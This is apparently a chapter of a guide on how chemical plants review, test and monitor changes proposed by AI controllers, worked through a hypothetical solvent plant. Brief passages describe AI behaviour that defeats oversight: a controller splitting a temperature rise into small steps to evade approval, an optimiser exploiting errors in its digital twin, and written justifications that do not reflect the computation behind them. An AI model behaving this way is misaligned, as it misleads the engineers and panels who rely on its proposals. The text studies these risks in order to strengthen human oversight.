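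As a rule of thumb, reaction rates roughly double with every 10 °C rise, so an 8 °C rise would speed up the reaction by about 70% if the concentrations stayed the same. Unwanted reactions would speed up too, some of them perhaps more. The 6% gain in output therefore doesn't indicate how large the risk is. The new gas route could also let impurities that used to leave with the off-gas build up in the loop. If the plant applied the American nuclear criteria, the possibility of a new type of accident would be enough to require top-level approval, even before anyone had calculated its probability.

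The panel would still examine the proposal first and report its findings to the board, which would then decide. Whether a regulator must agree depends on the country and on the plant's permits. OSHA's rule alone would not require consent, but an environmental permit might. European law also places duties on companies that modify sites with major-accident hazards.

The temperature rise and the new gas route should be reviewed as one proposal. A hotter reactor gives off a different amount and mixture of gas, so separate reviewers could each approve one change assuming the other won't happen. Splitting the temperature rise into sixteen steps of 0.5 °C should not let the controller avoid approval. If the baseline stays fixed at 150 °C, the controller could take the first two steps without approval, but the third would need an operator's approval, the seventh would need the panel's, and the eleventh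 would exceed the safe range.

Someone other than the AI system should assign the approval level, and uncertain cases should go up a level. Software can check whether a proposed value is within the approved ranges, but an engineer who knows the unit should judge whether the change could create a new kind of accident. That engineer may not be on site at night. For such times, Mundy describes an emergency route in which competent staff on shift carry out a shortened review and others complete the full assessment at the first opportunity. A plant should reserve this route for urgent problems and not use it for a change such as a 6% increase in output.

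The levels also have to be workable. Mundy warns that people may try to get around a review process that is too slow. Even in a well-run plant, an AI system that submits forty proposals a week could lead reviewers to do the same by signing proposals without reading them. The operating company can cap the number of proposals the system submits so that the panel has time for each one.

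## How a multidisciplinary panel reviews a proposed change

A review panel is a group of specialists who examine a proposed change and advise or decide on it. Some hazards, like the nitrate corrosion at Flixborough, are discovered only when people from different fields combine what they know. A panel brings these people together before the plant is changed and gives them the time and standing to object.

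### Who sits on the panel

The solvent-plant proposal, to run the reactor at 158 °C and return part of the off-gas to the feed, raises different concerns for each specialist:

| Member | What this person may notice and the others miss |
|---|---|
| Process engineer | Side reactions speed up at 158 °C, and impurities may collect in the new gas loop. |
| Control engineer | The loop connects the feed to the reactor pressure, so two controls that used to work separately may now disturb each other. |
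| Safety engineer | The designers sized the relief valve for a reactor at 150 °C. |
| Control-room operator | One of the alarms sounds so often that crews have stopped reacting to it. |
| Maintenance technician | A valve that the drawings show as automatic has been sticking since spring. |
| AI specialist | The training data contain no hours above 153 °C, so the predicted gain is an extrapolation. |
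| Environmental specialist | With less gas to burn, the burner may run cooler and destroy less of what reaches it. |
| Public-health specialist | A concentration that healthy workers tolerate may harm a neighbour with asthma. |

In *The Competence Shadow*, Umair Siddique (2026) divides competence in safety engineering into domain knowledge, command of standards, operational experience, understanding of context, and judgement. Siddique argues that hardly anyone is strong in all five. The operator and the technician are especially valuable when an AI system made the proposal, because the system may have had every drawing and data file but no record that a valve sticks. The public-health specialist can estimate harm to neighbours but doesn't represent them, so the neighbours need their own way to take part.

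### Quorum, independence and the power to refuse

Condition 13 of the British nuclear site licence, which requires each licensee to set up a nuclear safety committee, is a useful model for a panel's rules. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* (March 2026 edition) contains the full condition. The licensee must appoint at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of its operation. A meeting needs five members, one of them independent, and deputies don't count. ONR receives each member's qualifications and experience and can object to an appointment. The committee can give advice only in a properly constituted meeting, so a manager can't gather members' opinions separately instead. ONR must receive a full record within 14 days.

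The quorum requires a number of members but no particular disciplines, so five members could meet without anyone who understands corrosion, or without anyone who understands the AI system. A panel at a chemical plant could avoid this by listing, for each proposal, the specialists who must be present.

Under ONR's test, members who benefit from the licensee in any way beyond their committee fees are not independent, which rules out employees, directors, consultants and contractors. Retired staff may join, but not as the only independent member. By this test, engineers from the company that sold the AI controller could present the proposal and answer questions but could not count as independent reviewers. An operating company should also avoid appointing a panel chair whose bonus depends on output.

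When members disagree, ONR expects the chairperson to acknowledge the differences of professional opinion and have them recorded. If the operator on the solvent plant's panel doubts that the crew could cope with a faster reactor, the board should read that doubt in the operator's own words, even if the other seven members are satisfied.

The nuclear safety committee can advise that a safety submission is inadequate and recommend that management reject it, but it cannot refuse a change itself because management decides. ONR thinks that requiring the committee to approve or endorse proposals could undermine its advisory role, presumably because people who have approved something have a stake in defending it. The committee has influence because a licensee that rejects its advice must notify ONR as soon as practicable and give reasons.

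This arrangement would be much weaker at a chemical plant that has no regulator to notify. A panel there needs the power to refuse changes at its own level, such as retraining the controller with a new input. For changes that go to the board, the board could overrule the panel only by giving written reasons that the panel and the workforce can read.

The nuclear model fits the solvent plant badly in one respect. ONR keeps environmental protection out of the committee's formal terms of reference because ONR has no power under the nuclear licence to approve environmental arrangements. At the solvent plant, the same gas stream affects both the explosion risk and the emissions, so one panel should consider them together.

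### What the AI system must supply

Before the panel meets, it needs a file on the proposal that covers at least six things:

- **Objective:** what the AI system maximised, and whether emissions and equipment wear counted against the score
- **Data:** which instruments and months it used, and the highest temperature in the records
- **Assumptions:** for example, that the catalyst ages no faster at 158 °C
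- **Rejected alternatives:** what else it considered and why it scored lower
- **Uncertainty:** a range for the predicted gain, and the conditions in which the model is extrapolating
- **A way back:** how the crew returns to 150 °C and isolates the new pipe, and how long that takes

The rejected alternatives can save the panel a lot of work, though they are easy to leave out. For example, the company might prefer to run at 155 °C, which is still within the safe range, if that would yield half of the gain without any new pipework.

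*ChemE-as-Code* (2026) describes an open-source platform on which AI agents design chemical plants, and its rules show how to keep such a file reliable. The agents must mark values as given, assumed or calculated, and record the versions of the simulation software. They must never overwrite a given or assumed value with a simulated result, and must report any disagreement between the two as a finding. Agents may not always follow written instructions, so an engineer should still trace a few values back to their origin.

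### Explanations and independent recalculation

The file will probably include a well-written justification, but the panel shouldn't treat it as a record of why the AI system chose the design. An optimiser that searches thousands of simulated designs gives each one a score and has no reasons in the ordinary sense. If a language model then writes the justification, the text will fit the result but need not match the calculation that ranked the design first. A proposal that comes entirely from a language model has the same weakness, because the explanation is another output of the model, not a log of its computation.

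An editorial from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) describes asking the chatbot Meta AI in 2024 whether 4.9 or 4.11 was larger. The chatbot correctly chose 4.9, but when asked why, it answered that 4.9 was larger by 0.78. A reader could catch the error only by doing the subtraction, which gives 0.79.

Fluency makes advice seem more credible, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). But *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. A panel should therefore ask for explanations that include something it can check, such as a flow, a heat balance or a predicted temperature.

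Independent recalculation means an engineer works out the important numbers without using the AI system's model, and preferably before reading the system's justification. Some of this is simple arithmetic. Suppose the solvent plant's records show that 95 kg of every 100 kg of raw material ends up in the product. Even a perfect process could only raise this to 100 kg, a gain of 5.3%, so the promised 6% is impossible at the present feed rate. Either the simulator is wrong, or the AI system has assumed a higher feed rate, which would release still more heat in a reactor that is already running hotter.

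The engineer can also test the stated reason for the change. If most of the gain is supposed to come from recovered off-gas, removing the return line from the simulation should eliminate most of the gain. If it doesn't, the stated reason is wrong, although the proposal might still be good.

Such checks have found errors in practice. *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations* (2026) describes an AI agent that analysed a simulated methanol process, suggested improvements and carried out one of them to raise the product's purity. The change worked, but the agent oversimplified complex interactions and made minor calculation errors. The paper concludes that expert oversight remains important.

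### A hazard and operability study of the gas-return line

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method of questioning a design section by section, spread through the chemical industry after Flixborough, according to a guide from the UK Ministry of Defence. In the nuclear model, the safety committee doesn't do this kind of checking itself. The solvent plant could likewise ask a smaller team to carry out the study and report to the panel.

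The team first chooses a section, here the new pipe and blower that carry off-gas back to the reactor feed. It writes down the design intent, which is to move gas towards the reactor at a set flow and temperature. It then combines each property with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "as well as" to produce deviations. For every credible deviation, the team looks for causes, works out the consequences, lists the existing safeguards and decides whether they are good enough.

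When the team considers "reverse flow", it asks what would happen if the blower stopped while the feed pumps kept running. Liquid raw material would flow backwards through the pipe to the burner, where it could start a large fire. The drawing shows a non-return valve, but the maintenance technician points out that valves of this type stick in dirty gas. The team therefore recommends an automatic valve that closes when the blower stops, and names the engineer who will specify it.

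The other deviations get the same treatment:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Blower trips | All the off-gas reaches the burner at once | Burner controls | Test the burner at full load |
| More flow | Control valve sticks open | Reactor pressure rises | Relief valve | Recalculate its size for 158 °C |
| Lower temperature | Missing insulation in winter | Liquid collects and damages the blower | None | Add a drain and heating |
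| Impurities as well as off-gas | Gas that used to leave now returns | Impurities build up in the reactor | Weekly sample | Calculate the new level and sample every shift |

The last row shows why the process engineer worries about impurities. Suppose an impurity enters with the feed, does not react and can leave only with the off-gas. If half of the gas returns on every pass, the amount in the loop approaches

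1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2

times its old level. If the AI system later raised the returned share to 90%, the level would be ten times the original. A limit on the returned share therefore belongs in the panel's conditions.

HAZOP works only as well as the team that carries it out. *Multi‐Criteria Decision‐Making Methodologies Applied to Hazard and Operability* (2025) describes it as systematic and thorough but also laborious, repetitive and easy to misapply. AIChE's list of ten common mistakes in hazard analyses includes stopping at overpressure, overlooking where a relief valve discharges, and involving too few of the right people. A team that ended its analysis where the second row of the table ends would make the first of these mistakes. It should also ask what bursts, who is nearby, and where the gas goes when the relief valve opens.

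### A layer of protection analysis of the proposal

A HAZOP identifies what could go wrong but usually gives only a rough idea of how often. Layer of protection analysis takes one accident scenario and multiplies the frequency of the initial failure by the probability that each protective layer fails when the plant needs it. With invented figures, the analysis of a cooling failure looks like this:

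| | At 150 °C | At 158 °C with gas return |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling fails | 0.1 a year | 0.1 a year |
| Operators fail to stop the temperature rise | 0.1 | 1 |
| Safety instrumented system fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Relief valve fails to protect the reactor | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Accident frequency | 0.000001 a year | 0.0001 a year |

The risk rises from one in a million a year to one in ten thousand, a hundredfold increase for a 6% gain in output.

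The calculation no longer includes the operators because they don't have enough time to act. If the uncooled reactor heats up by 1 °C a minute from 150 °C, it reaches the automatic shutdown at 165 °C in 15 minutes. Starting at 158 °C, it has only 7 °C left to rise and reacts about 70% faster, so it takes roughly four minutes. The relief valve also gets a worse figure because, in some scenarios, a hotter reactor produces vapour faster than the valve can release it.

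The panel can now see that the proposal needs two changes to be safe. A larger relief valve would bring the valve's failure probability back to 0.01 and reduce the accident frequency to one in a hundred thousand a year. A second automatic shutdown that fails at most one time in ten would provide the remaining tenfold reduction. The company can then compare the cost of both with the value of the extra solvent.

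These figures are usually uncertain by at least a factor of ten. The hundredfold increase is more reliable than either total, because the frequency of cooling failures and the safety instrumented system's failure rate are the same in both columns and cancel out.

Multiplying the figures is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose that, at 150 °C, the operators' alarm and the safety instrumented system used the same temperature sensor, and that sensor faults caused half of the system's failures. Those faults would also leave the operators without a warning. The chance that both layers fail would rise from 0.001 to 0.0055, making the accident more than five times as likely as the figures in the table imply. An AI controller that regulates the cooling and also filters the operators' alarms can link the layers in a similar way, because a single fault in it could start the accident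 and hide it from the operators.

### The Equinor framework

Equinor, the Norwegian energy company, has tried to fit AI into this kind of analysis. In Norway's oil and gas industry, a safety barrier is a technical or human measure that prevents an accident or limits its consequences. *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025) describes three roles an AI system can have. It can be part of a technical barrier, for example by shutting down equipment. It can affect how well a technical barrier works, for example by detecting faults in it. Or it can affect how well people carry out safety-critical tasks, for example by diagnosing a problem when many alarms go off at once in the control room.

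The framework groups the pitfalls under three headings. Technical pitfalls include badly chosen reward functions and training data that contains many examples of normal operation but few accidents. Interaction pitfalls include operators relying on the AI too much or too little. Organisational pitfalls include lost skills, unclear responsibilities and a lack of resources to maintain the model. A panel could use these headings as a checklist. Ringstad and his colleagues also criticise other approaches for treating human oversight as the ultimate safeguard without establishing that it is feasible.

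The solvent-plant proposal fits none of the three roles well, because the AI system isn't part of a barrier but proposes a change that would weaken two barriers. Ringstad and colleagues recognise that barriers also depend on design and suggest extending their approach to such factors. Their framework is still a concept that needs practical tools, and they don't test it on a plant in the paper. Its main advantage is that an operating company can add AI to the accident analyses it already does instead of running a separate "AI risk" exercise that leaves out the relief valve.

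### Language models as assistants in hazard reviews

Some companies already use language models to draft hazard analyses, and the studies so far support using them as assistants but not as replacements for the team. The most relevant study, *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), compared HAZOP worksheets from four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, with a worksheet by experts. Each model received the same plant diagram and a standard prompt, and their worksheets ran to dozens of pages.

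All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their accident scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet, so fewer than 13 would have been valid even at the top of that range. A worksheet can score high on similarity with mostly invalid scenarios because statements such as "the valve fails open" and "the valve fails closed" share most of their words. The models also tended to propose procedural safeguards, such as instructions and checks, instead of a varied set of protections. For the solvent plant, such a worksheet might list more operator training when the reactor needs a larger relief valve.

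Studies of other methods and industries had similar results. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, applied ChatGPT to an automatic braking system and an electricity-demand system. Its analysis could be inadequate without human intervention, though they thought it might outperform experts with careful design. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in the unaided analyses of both ChatGPT and Gemini. In an earlier study that Siddique cites, 64% of a language model's answers contained useful information. In another, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT listed.

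*SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark built from real hazard analyses in the car industry, points out that most of this research consists of case studies. The evidence on HAZOP is also ageing, since GPT-4o came out in 2024. Current models would probably do better, but an operating company should repeat a test like Lee's on its own plant before relying on that.

Walter Frank, a process safety consultant, argued for caution in *Artificial intelligence (AI) and process safety* (2024). He asked AI systems for help with process safety problems and collected examples of errors and insufficient answers. He had hoped that AI could replace the knowledge plants lose when senior staff retire and younger staff change jobs. He especially warned less experienced people, who most need the help and are least able to spot a mistake.

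David Jamieson is more hopeful in *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room*. His consultancy, Salus Technical, built HAZOP.AI during a five-day hackathon. The tool retrieves relevant past incidents, suggests questions for the team and fills in part of the worksheet. More than 150 companies signed up for a free trial. Jamieson has a commercial interest, but he reports that some invented failure modes remained however carefully the team wrote the prompts, and he doesn't expect AI to replace human expertise. His design also addresses part of Frank's concern, because even a junior engineer can look up a past incident.

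Others who expect AI to improve reviews differ mainly on where to begin. AIChE's *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Process Safety Studies* recommends starting with rule-based software, because most plants lack the labelled data that machine learning needs. Texas A&M University's *Artificial + human intelligence merge in the world of process safety systems* argues for using AI alongside human judgement, and lists biased judgement and conflicts between the two among the risks. The newsletter article *Artificial Intelligence and Process Safety* suggests testing an AI-generated analysis by asking whether an engineer would sign it knowing that an experienced investigator would examine it after an accident.

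### How experts respond to automated advice

A panel of experts is a good safeguard only if its members notice when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built up trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

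The researchers simulated the AI, so these numbers don't predict how often radiologists err with a real product. They do show that experience helps but is not enough. The design also resembles the situation at a plant where people have come to trust an AI system after a year of good proposals.

People also defer to AI more when its work is hard to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports on 223 health professionals who were less accurate with wrong AI advice than without AI. Recalculating a heat balance takes much more effort than correcting a label, so a panel is probably more tempted to defer.

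A panel could also make the opposite mistake and turn down a proposal that would have made the plant safer. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who could use it had access to good advice but gained little from it.

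The order of work may matter more than the quality of the model. Siddique compares four ways to combine people and AI:

- The AI drafts the analysis and people review it.
- People and the AI work separately, and a lead analyst combines the results.
- People do the analysis, and the AI handles only formatting and cross-references.
- People do a first analysis, then ask the AI what they missed.

Siddique considers the first arrangement the riskiest. The draft determines what reviewers look for, checking it uses up their time, and they tend to doubt any hazard that the AI didn't list. Managers may also shorten the review because the draft took only minutes. In his model these four effects multiply, so if each left reviewers with 80% of their ability to find hazards, together they would leave about 41%. The theory is plausible, but its numbers are poorly supported. For instance, he estimates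 that reviewers spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking the draft, but he didn't measure this.

Experiments support part of his advice. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied on AI less when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. For the solvent plant, the team should finish its own HAZOP of the gas-return line and then compare it with the AI's. This takes longer than editing the AI's draft, but it identifies hazards that appear on only one list and need to be checked again.

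### Where a panel fails

Suppose the solvent plant's panel meets for six hours a week and needs three hours to review a proposal properly. It can review two a week, but if the AI system submits forty, each gets nine minutes, which is barely enough to read the summary. Heavy workloads also make people more likely to accept automated advice without checking it, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*. The company should therefore base any cap on proposals on the panel's available hours. It should also not let the AI system alone choose which two the panel sees. An engineer can choose them and occasionally pull a discarded proposal for review.

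Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all miss the same hazard. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Faizan Iqbal, 2026) tested five language models on 60 scenarios. The models were nearly perfect at spotting a single reading above its limit, but none gave a precautionary warning when several readings were high at once and each was still below its own limit. The failure wasn't total, since one model scored 0.592 out of 1 on another measure in these scenarios. The study is a single-author preprint, and the models it tested, including GPT-4o, are no longer the newest. Still, an optimiser tends to push several variables towards their limits together, and a second language model reviewing the change might not notice. Human reviewers also miss the same hazards when they have all trained at the same company or learned from the same accident reports.

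A panel can miss a hazard that none of its members recognises. A bulletin from the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes an incident at a refinery run by Equilon. The supervisor and operators analysed the situation together and planned how to empty a large drum. The flange at the bottom felt relatively cool, so they wrongly concluded that the contents were cool too. They had discussed the change before making it, as a panel would, but nobody recognised that the flange could be cool when the contents were not.

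A thermal specialist might have done so, which is a reason to bring in outsiders when a proposal takes the plant into unfamiliar conditions. Equilon moved the controls for the equipment used to open the drum so that workers could stand farther away, and this kind of precaution is useful even when no such specialist exists. For the solvent plant, the panel could require the company to keep people away from the reactor during the first runs at 158 °C, which would protect them even from a hazard the panel had missed.

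## Testing a change before and after it goes live

A review panel works from drawings, calculations and simulations, so it can approve a change that fails on the real equipment. Engineers limit the damage by introducing the change in stages. They start where a failure would do almost no harm, and put the running plant at risk only after the change has passed every test that can be done elsewhere.

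### The five stages

The solvent plant's retrained controller, which takes input from a new off-gas analyser, might go through the stages below. The figures are invented. The panel should set its own before testing starts, because people who have just seen a disappointing result are tempted to relax the standard.

| Stage | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The reactor stays below 155 °C in all 500 simulated upsets | The new version does worse than the old one in any upset |
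| Hardware in the loop | Conventional control takes over within two seconds every time engineers cut the connection | A command arrives late or in the wrong units |
| Shadow mode | Four weeks have included a change of feed, and engineers can explain every large disagreement with the operators | The controller would have broken a limit |
| Supervised trial on one unit | The controller has handled 20 real disturbances within its limits | An operator has to step in for safety |
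| Wider use | Each further unit has passed its own shadow period and trial | Controllers on neighbouring units disturb each other |

In a simulator, engineers can run a year of operation overnight and cause accidents that nobody would risk on a real reactor, but they cannot observe effects that the simulator's equations leave out. At Fadhili, engineers also used simulation to check how the agents behaved near operating limits, according to Engineer Live.

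In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the real control computer exchanges real signals with a simulated process. These tests expose slow communications, mismatched units and failed handovers to the fallback, but they use the same process model and so repeat its errors. CISA and its partner agencies recommend starting with crude, quick tests, then moving to realistic test systems that include hardware in the loop, and only then testing on production equipment.

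Shadow mode is the first stage of testing that uses live instrument readings, including noisy and frozen ones. The AI's outputs have no effect on the plant, which limits how well its choices can be compared with the operator's. If the AI would have opened the coolant valve at 10:00 but the operator left it closed, the reactor temperature at 10:05 reflects the operator's choice, and nobody can observe what the AI's choice would have done.

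Off-policy evaluation is a partial remedy. It estimates how a new policy would have performed from records of an old one, by giving each recorded action a in state s the weight

w = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

so that actions the new policy favours count for more. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) considers the method promising for process plants, which have plenty of records and much to lose from an untested policy. But if operators never ran the reactor hot with little coolant, no record exists to reweight, and that may be exactly where an optimiser would go.

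The supervised trial is the first stage in which the AI's actions affect the readings it receives next. It can reveal oscillations and unexpected reactions from the crew, but rare events and slow corrosion will probably not appear in a few weeks. Passing the trial should therefore require a minimum number of disturbances as well as days, because a month without disturbances tests very little. Wider use then exposes the AI to night shifts, other seasons and neighbouring units that share the same steam supply.

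The operating company usually sets these criteria itself. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry*, Yokogawa executive Hiroshi Tanoguchi said his company had checked the ENEOS model against Japanese government guidelines for evaluating AI reliability. Customers also do their own inspections, but he thought the industry needed third-party guidelines on what vendors may deliver.

### How digital twins fail

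A digital twin is a simulator that engineers keep matched to one plant using data from its instruments. A twin that matches the plant under normal conditions can still be wrong under other conditions. If the solvent plant's twin omits a side reaction that matters only above 155 °C, years of data from 150 °C will not reveal the omission.

Digital twins can perform well under conditions different from those used to calibrate them. *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* (2026) describes a model that researchers calibrated on one laboratory distillation and then used, without adjustment, to predict another with much less heating. The predictions were about as good as for the calibration run, though discrepancies remained, especially near the end of the distillation. This is encouraging for testing changes in heating, but both runs were ordinary, fault-free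 distillations on the same equipment.

Equipment also ages, so a heat exchanger with a year of deposits transfers less heat than its digital twin predicts. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Digital Twins with Context-Aware, Physics-Guided Deep Learning* (2025) describes such mismatches as important but underexplored. Errors can also spread between a twin's linked sub-models. For example, a wrong reactor temperature becomes a wrong input to the column model and then to the burner model.

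Faulty sensors are a harder problem because they can corrupt both the twin and the check on it. If a thermometer reads 3 °C low, engineers will calibrate the twin to that reading, so the twin and the thermometer will agree even though both are wrong.

One way to deal with these failures is to limit the twin's uses. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) presents a twin for ranking alternative control plans, with a person reviewing any change before it reaches the live controls. Another twin, in *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (2026), includes a check for conditions in which people should not trust it. Its developers tested it on two full-scale plants, one of which serves the equivalent of 350,000 people near Copenhagen. They trained it on the earliest records, set the check's thresholds on a later period and tested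 it on the latest. This is a stricter test than splitting the days at random, which would put test days next to training days that closely resemble them.

### How an optimiser exploits errors in the twin

An optimiser makes the twin's errors matter more because it tends to choose designs whose performance the twin overestimates. Suppose an AI system tries 1,000 designs that would all perform the same as the existing plant, and the twin's prediction for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2%. On average, the design with the best prediction will appear to be about 6.5% better than the existing plant. The 6% gain predicted for the solvent plant could come entirely from this effect.

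*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, gives the problem a mathematical form. Let J(π) be the total reward of a policy π in the real plant, and J′(π) its reward in the twin. The twin is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J(π) > J(π′) but J′(π′) > J′(π)

so the twin favours the policy that is really worse. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. Making the twin more accurate reduces the harm but does not guarantee the right ranking. The theorem is less alarming than it may seem, because it shows only that such a pair exists. It doesn't show that training will find the pair or that the difference will matter. The researchers also derive a planning horizon within which reversals larger than a chosen size cannot occur, which favours controllers that plan minutes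 ahead over ones that plan weeks ahead.

Engineers can make exploitation less likely by subtracting a penalty from the reward where the twin is uncertain:

r′ = r − λu

Here r is the predicted reward, u measures the twin's uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. *Digital Twin Calibration with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this penalty when it optimises the policy, but seeks out uncertain conditions when it collects data, so that the twin improves there. On a chemical plant, this data collection needs care because the uncertain conditions may also be dangerous.

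*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) instead trains the simulator to be accurate where an optimiser is likely to push it. Policies trained in these simulators came close to the best achievable performance on standard control benchmarks, but were not tested in a plant.

### Measured gaps between simulation and reality

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) compares how an AI controller and a conventional rule-based one performed on the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt, first in simulation and then in reality. The controllers ran two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store.

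| | Simulation, 90 days: conventional | Simulation, 90 days: AI | Real network, 3 days: conventional | Real network, 3 days: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the AI controller cut costs by 18%. On the real network, it cost about 4% more than the conventional controller and let the temperature fall much further below target. It remained stable and still produced slightly lower emissions.

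The AI achieved almost the same efficiency in simulation and in the real test, while the conventional controller did 5 percentage points better in reality than in simulation. Part of the AI's predicted advantage may therefore have come from a simulator that underestimated the conventional controller's efficiency, which an engineer could easily miss. The real test lasted only three days and started from different storage temperatures for each controller, so some of the difference could be chance. Still, engineers can easily check for this kind of error by running the old controller through the simulator and comparing the result with plant records.

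The Darmstadt simulator had passed a reasonable validation. Over two days, its electricity and gas totals were within 6% and 5% of the measurements, respectively. But during calibration, several parameters had moved to the edge of their permitted ranges, which usually means that they are making up for something missing from the model or for a bad measurement. The AI had also behaved oddly in simulation, leaving one heat and power unit permanently off and repeatedly switching the heat store between charging and discharging. A reviewer could have questioned both behaviors before the real test.

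Experiments on other equipment had mixed results. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) compared controllers on four test signals. On three of the signals, the controller trained in simulation had errors 13% to 17% larger than one trained on the real actuator. Overall, it did no better than a conventional controller with fixed settings. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026), a controller for a fusion machine tracked its targets closely in simulation but had persistent errors on the real machine. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to the input signals, which were smooth in simulation and noisy in the live experiment.

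Controllers trained in simulation can also work well on real systems. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a controller that Silvestri and colleagues trained on a simplified heat model of a real building. Over a two-month cooling season, it controlled the indoor temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller, without using more energy. Buildings warm and cool slowly and follow fairly simple physics, so a simple model can be good enough. A reactor with fast side reactions is probably a harder case than the building or the Darmstadt network.

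### What a trial without failures can prove

The first autonomous run at Yokkaichi lasted 35 days, or 840 hours, without a manual takeover. Suppose that dangerous failures happen at random at a constant rate of λ an hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean trial would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3 / T

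After 840 hours without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.0036 an hour, or one failure every 280 hours. The run therefore can't rule out a controller that fails about every 12 days.

More than four years of service at Yokkaichi provides much stronger evidence. If those roughly 35,000 hours were free of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would fall to 0.000086 an hour, or one failure every 16 months. Even that bound may be too low, because engineers modified the plant during a shutdown, and Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the same model stayed in use afterwards.

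Showing that a system fails less than once in a million hours would take about 3 million failure-free hours, or some 340 years. The solvent plant's original accident frequency in the layer of protection analysis was one in a million a year, which would take 3 million years to confirm by trial. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) is the classic source for this limit. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate very high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

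The calculation rests on several assumptions that a plant may not meet:

- The failure rate stays constant, although equipment wears out.
- Someone notices every failure, including a slow leak.
- Later operation resembles the trial.
- Nobody changes the controller or the plant.
- Failures occur independently of each other.

If failures happen mostly during upsets, the number of upsets in a trial matters more than its length in hours. If a controller handles both of the heavy rainstorms in a trial, the 95% upper bound on its chance of failing in the next one is 78%. Engineers would need about 300 successes to bring that bound below 1%. They can easily run 300 storms in a simulator, but the result depends on how well the simulator represents rain.

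*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines trials whose tests resemble each other. A long run without failures may mean only that the trial kept repeating one easy test, and an assessor needs other evidence to rule this out. In some cases a few failures can increase confidence, presumably because they show that the trial could expose faults. A companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), finds conditions under which doubts about independence hardly change the assessment. Both results depend on what the assessor had good reason to believe before the trial. An assessor might reasonably believe that a short shutdown program contains no faults. That belief is much harder to justify for a trained policy, since nobody can write down the correct action for every state.

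Most of the assurance must therefore come from the plant's structure. A fixed limit in the control system can reject any reactor setpoint above 151 °C whatever the policy outputs, and an engineer can read and test that limit in an afternoon. Independent protection helps even more. Suppose the controller fails dangerously at most 0.000086 times an hour, the bound from four clean years, and a separate safety instrumented system misses at most one demand in 100:

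0.000086 × 0.01 = 0.00000086 an hour

The combined rate is below one in a million an hour, and establishing it doesn't require a 340-year trial. Engineers can support the safety system's one-in-100 figure, which corresponds to a grade called a safety integrity level, by regularly testing a few simple parts. As in the panel's analysis, multiplying the figures is valid only if the two fail independently. The calculation also leaves out damage that the safety system can't detect, such as slow corrosion.

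### Monitoring after approval

An approval applies to the plant as it was during the tests. Afterwards, catalysts age, heat exchangers collect deposits and suppliers change the feed. A frozen model becomes less accurate as a result, and a model that keeps learning can stop behaving as it did in the tests.

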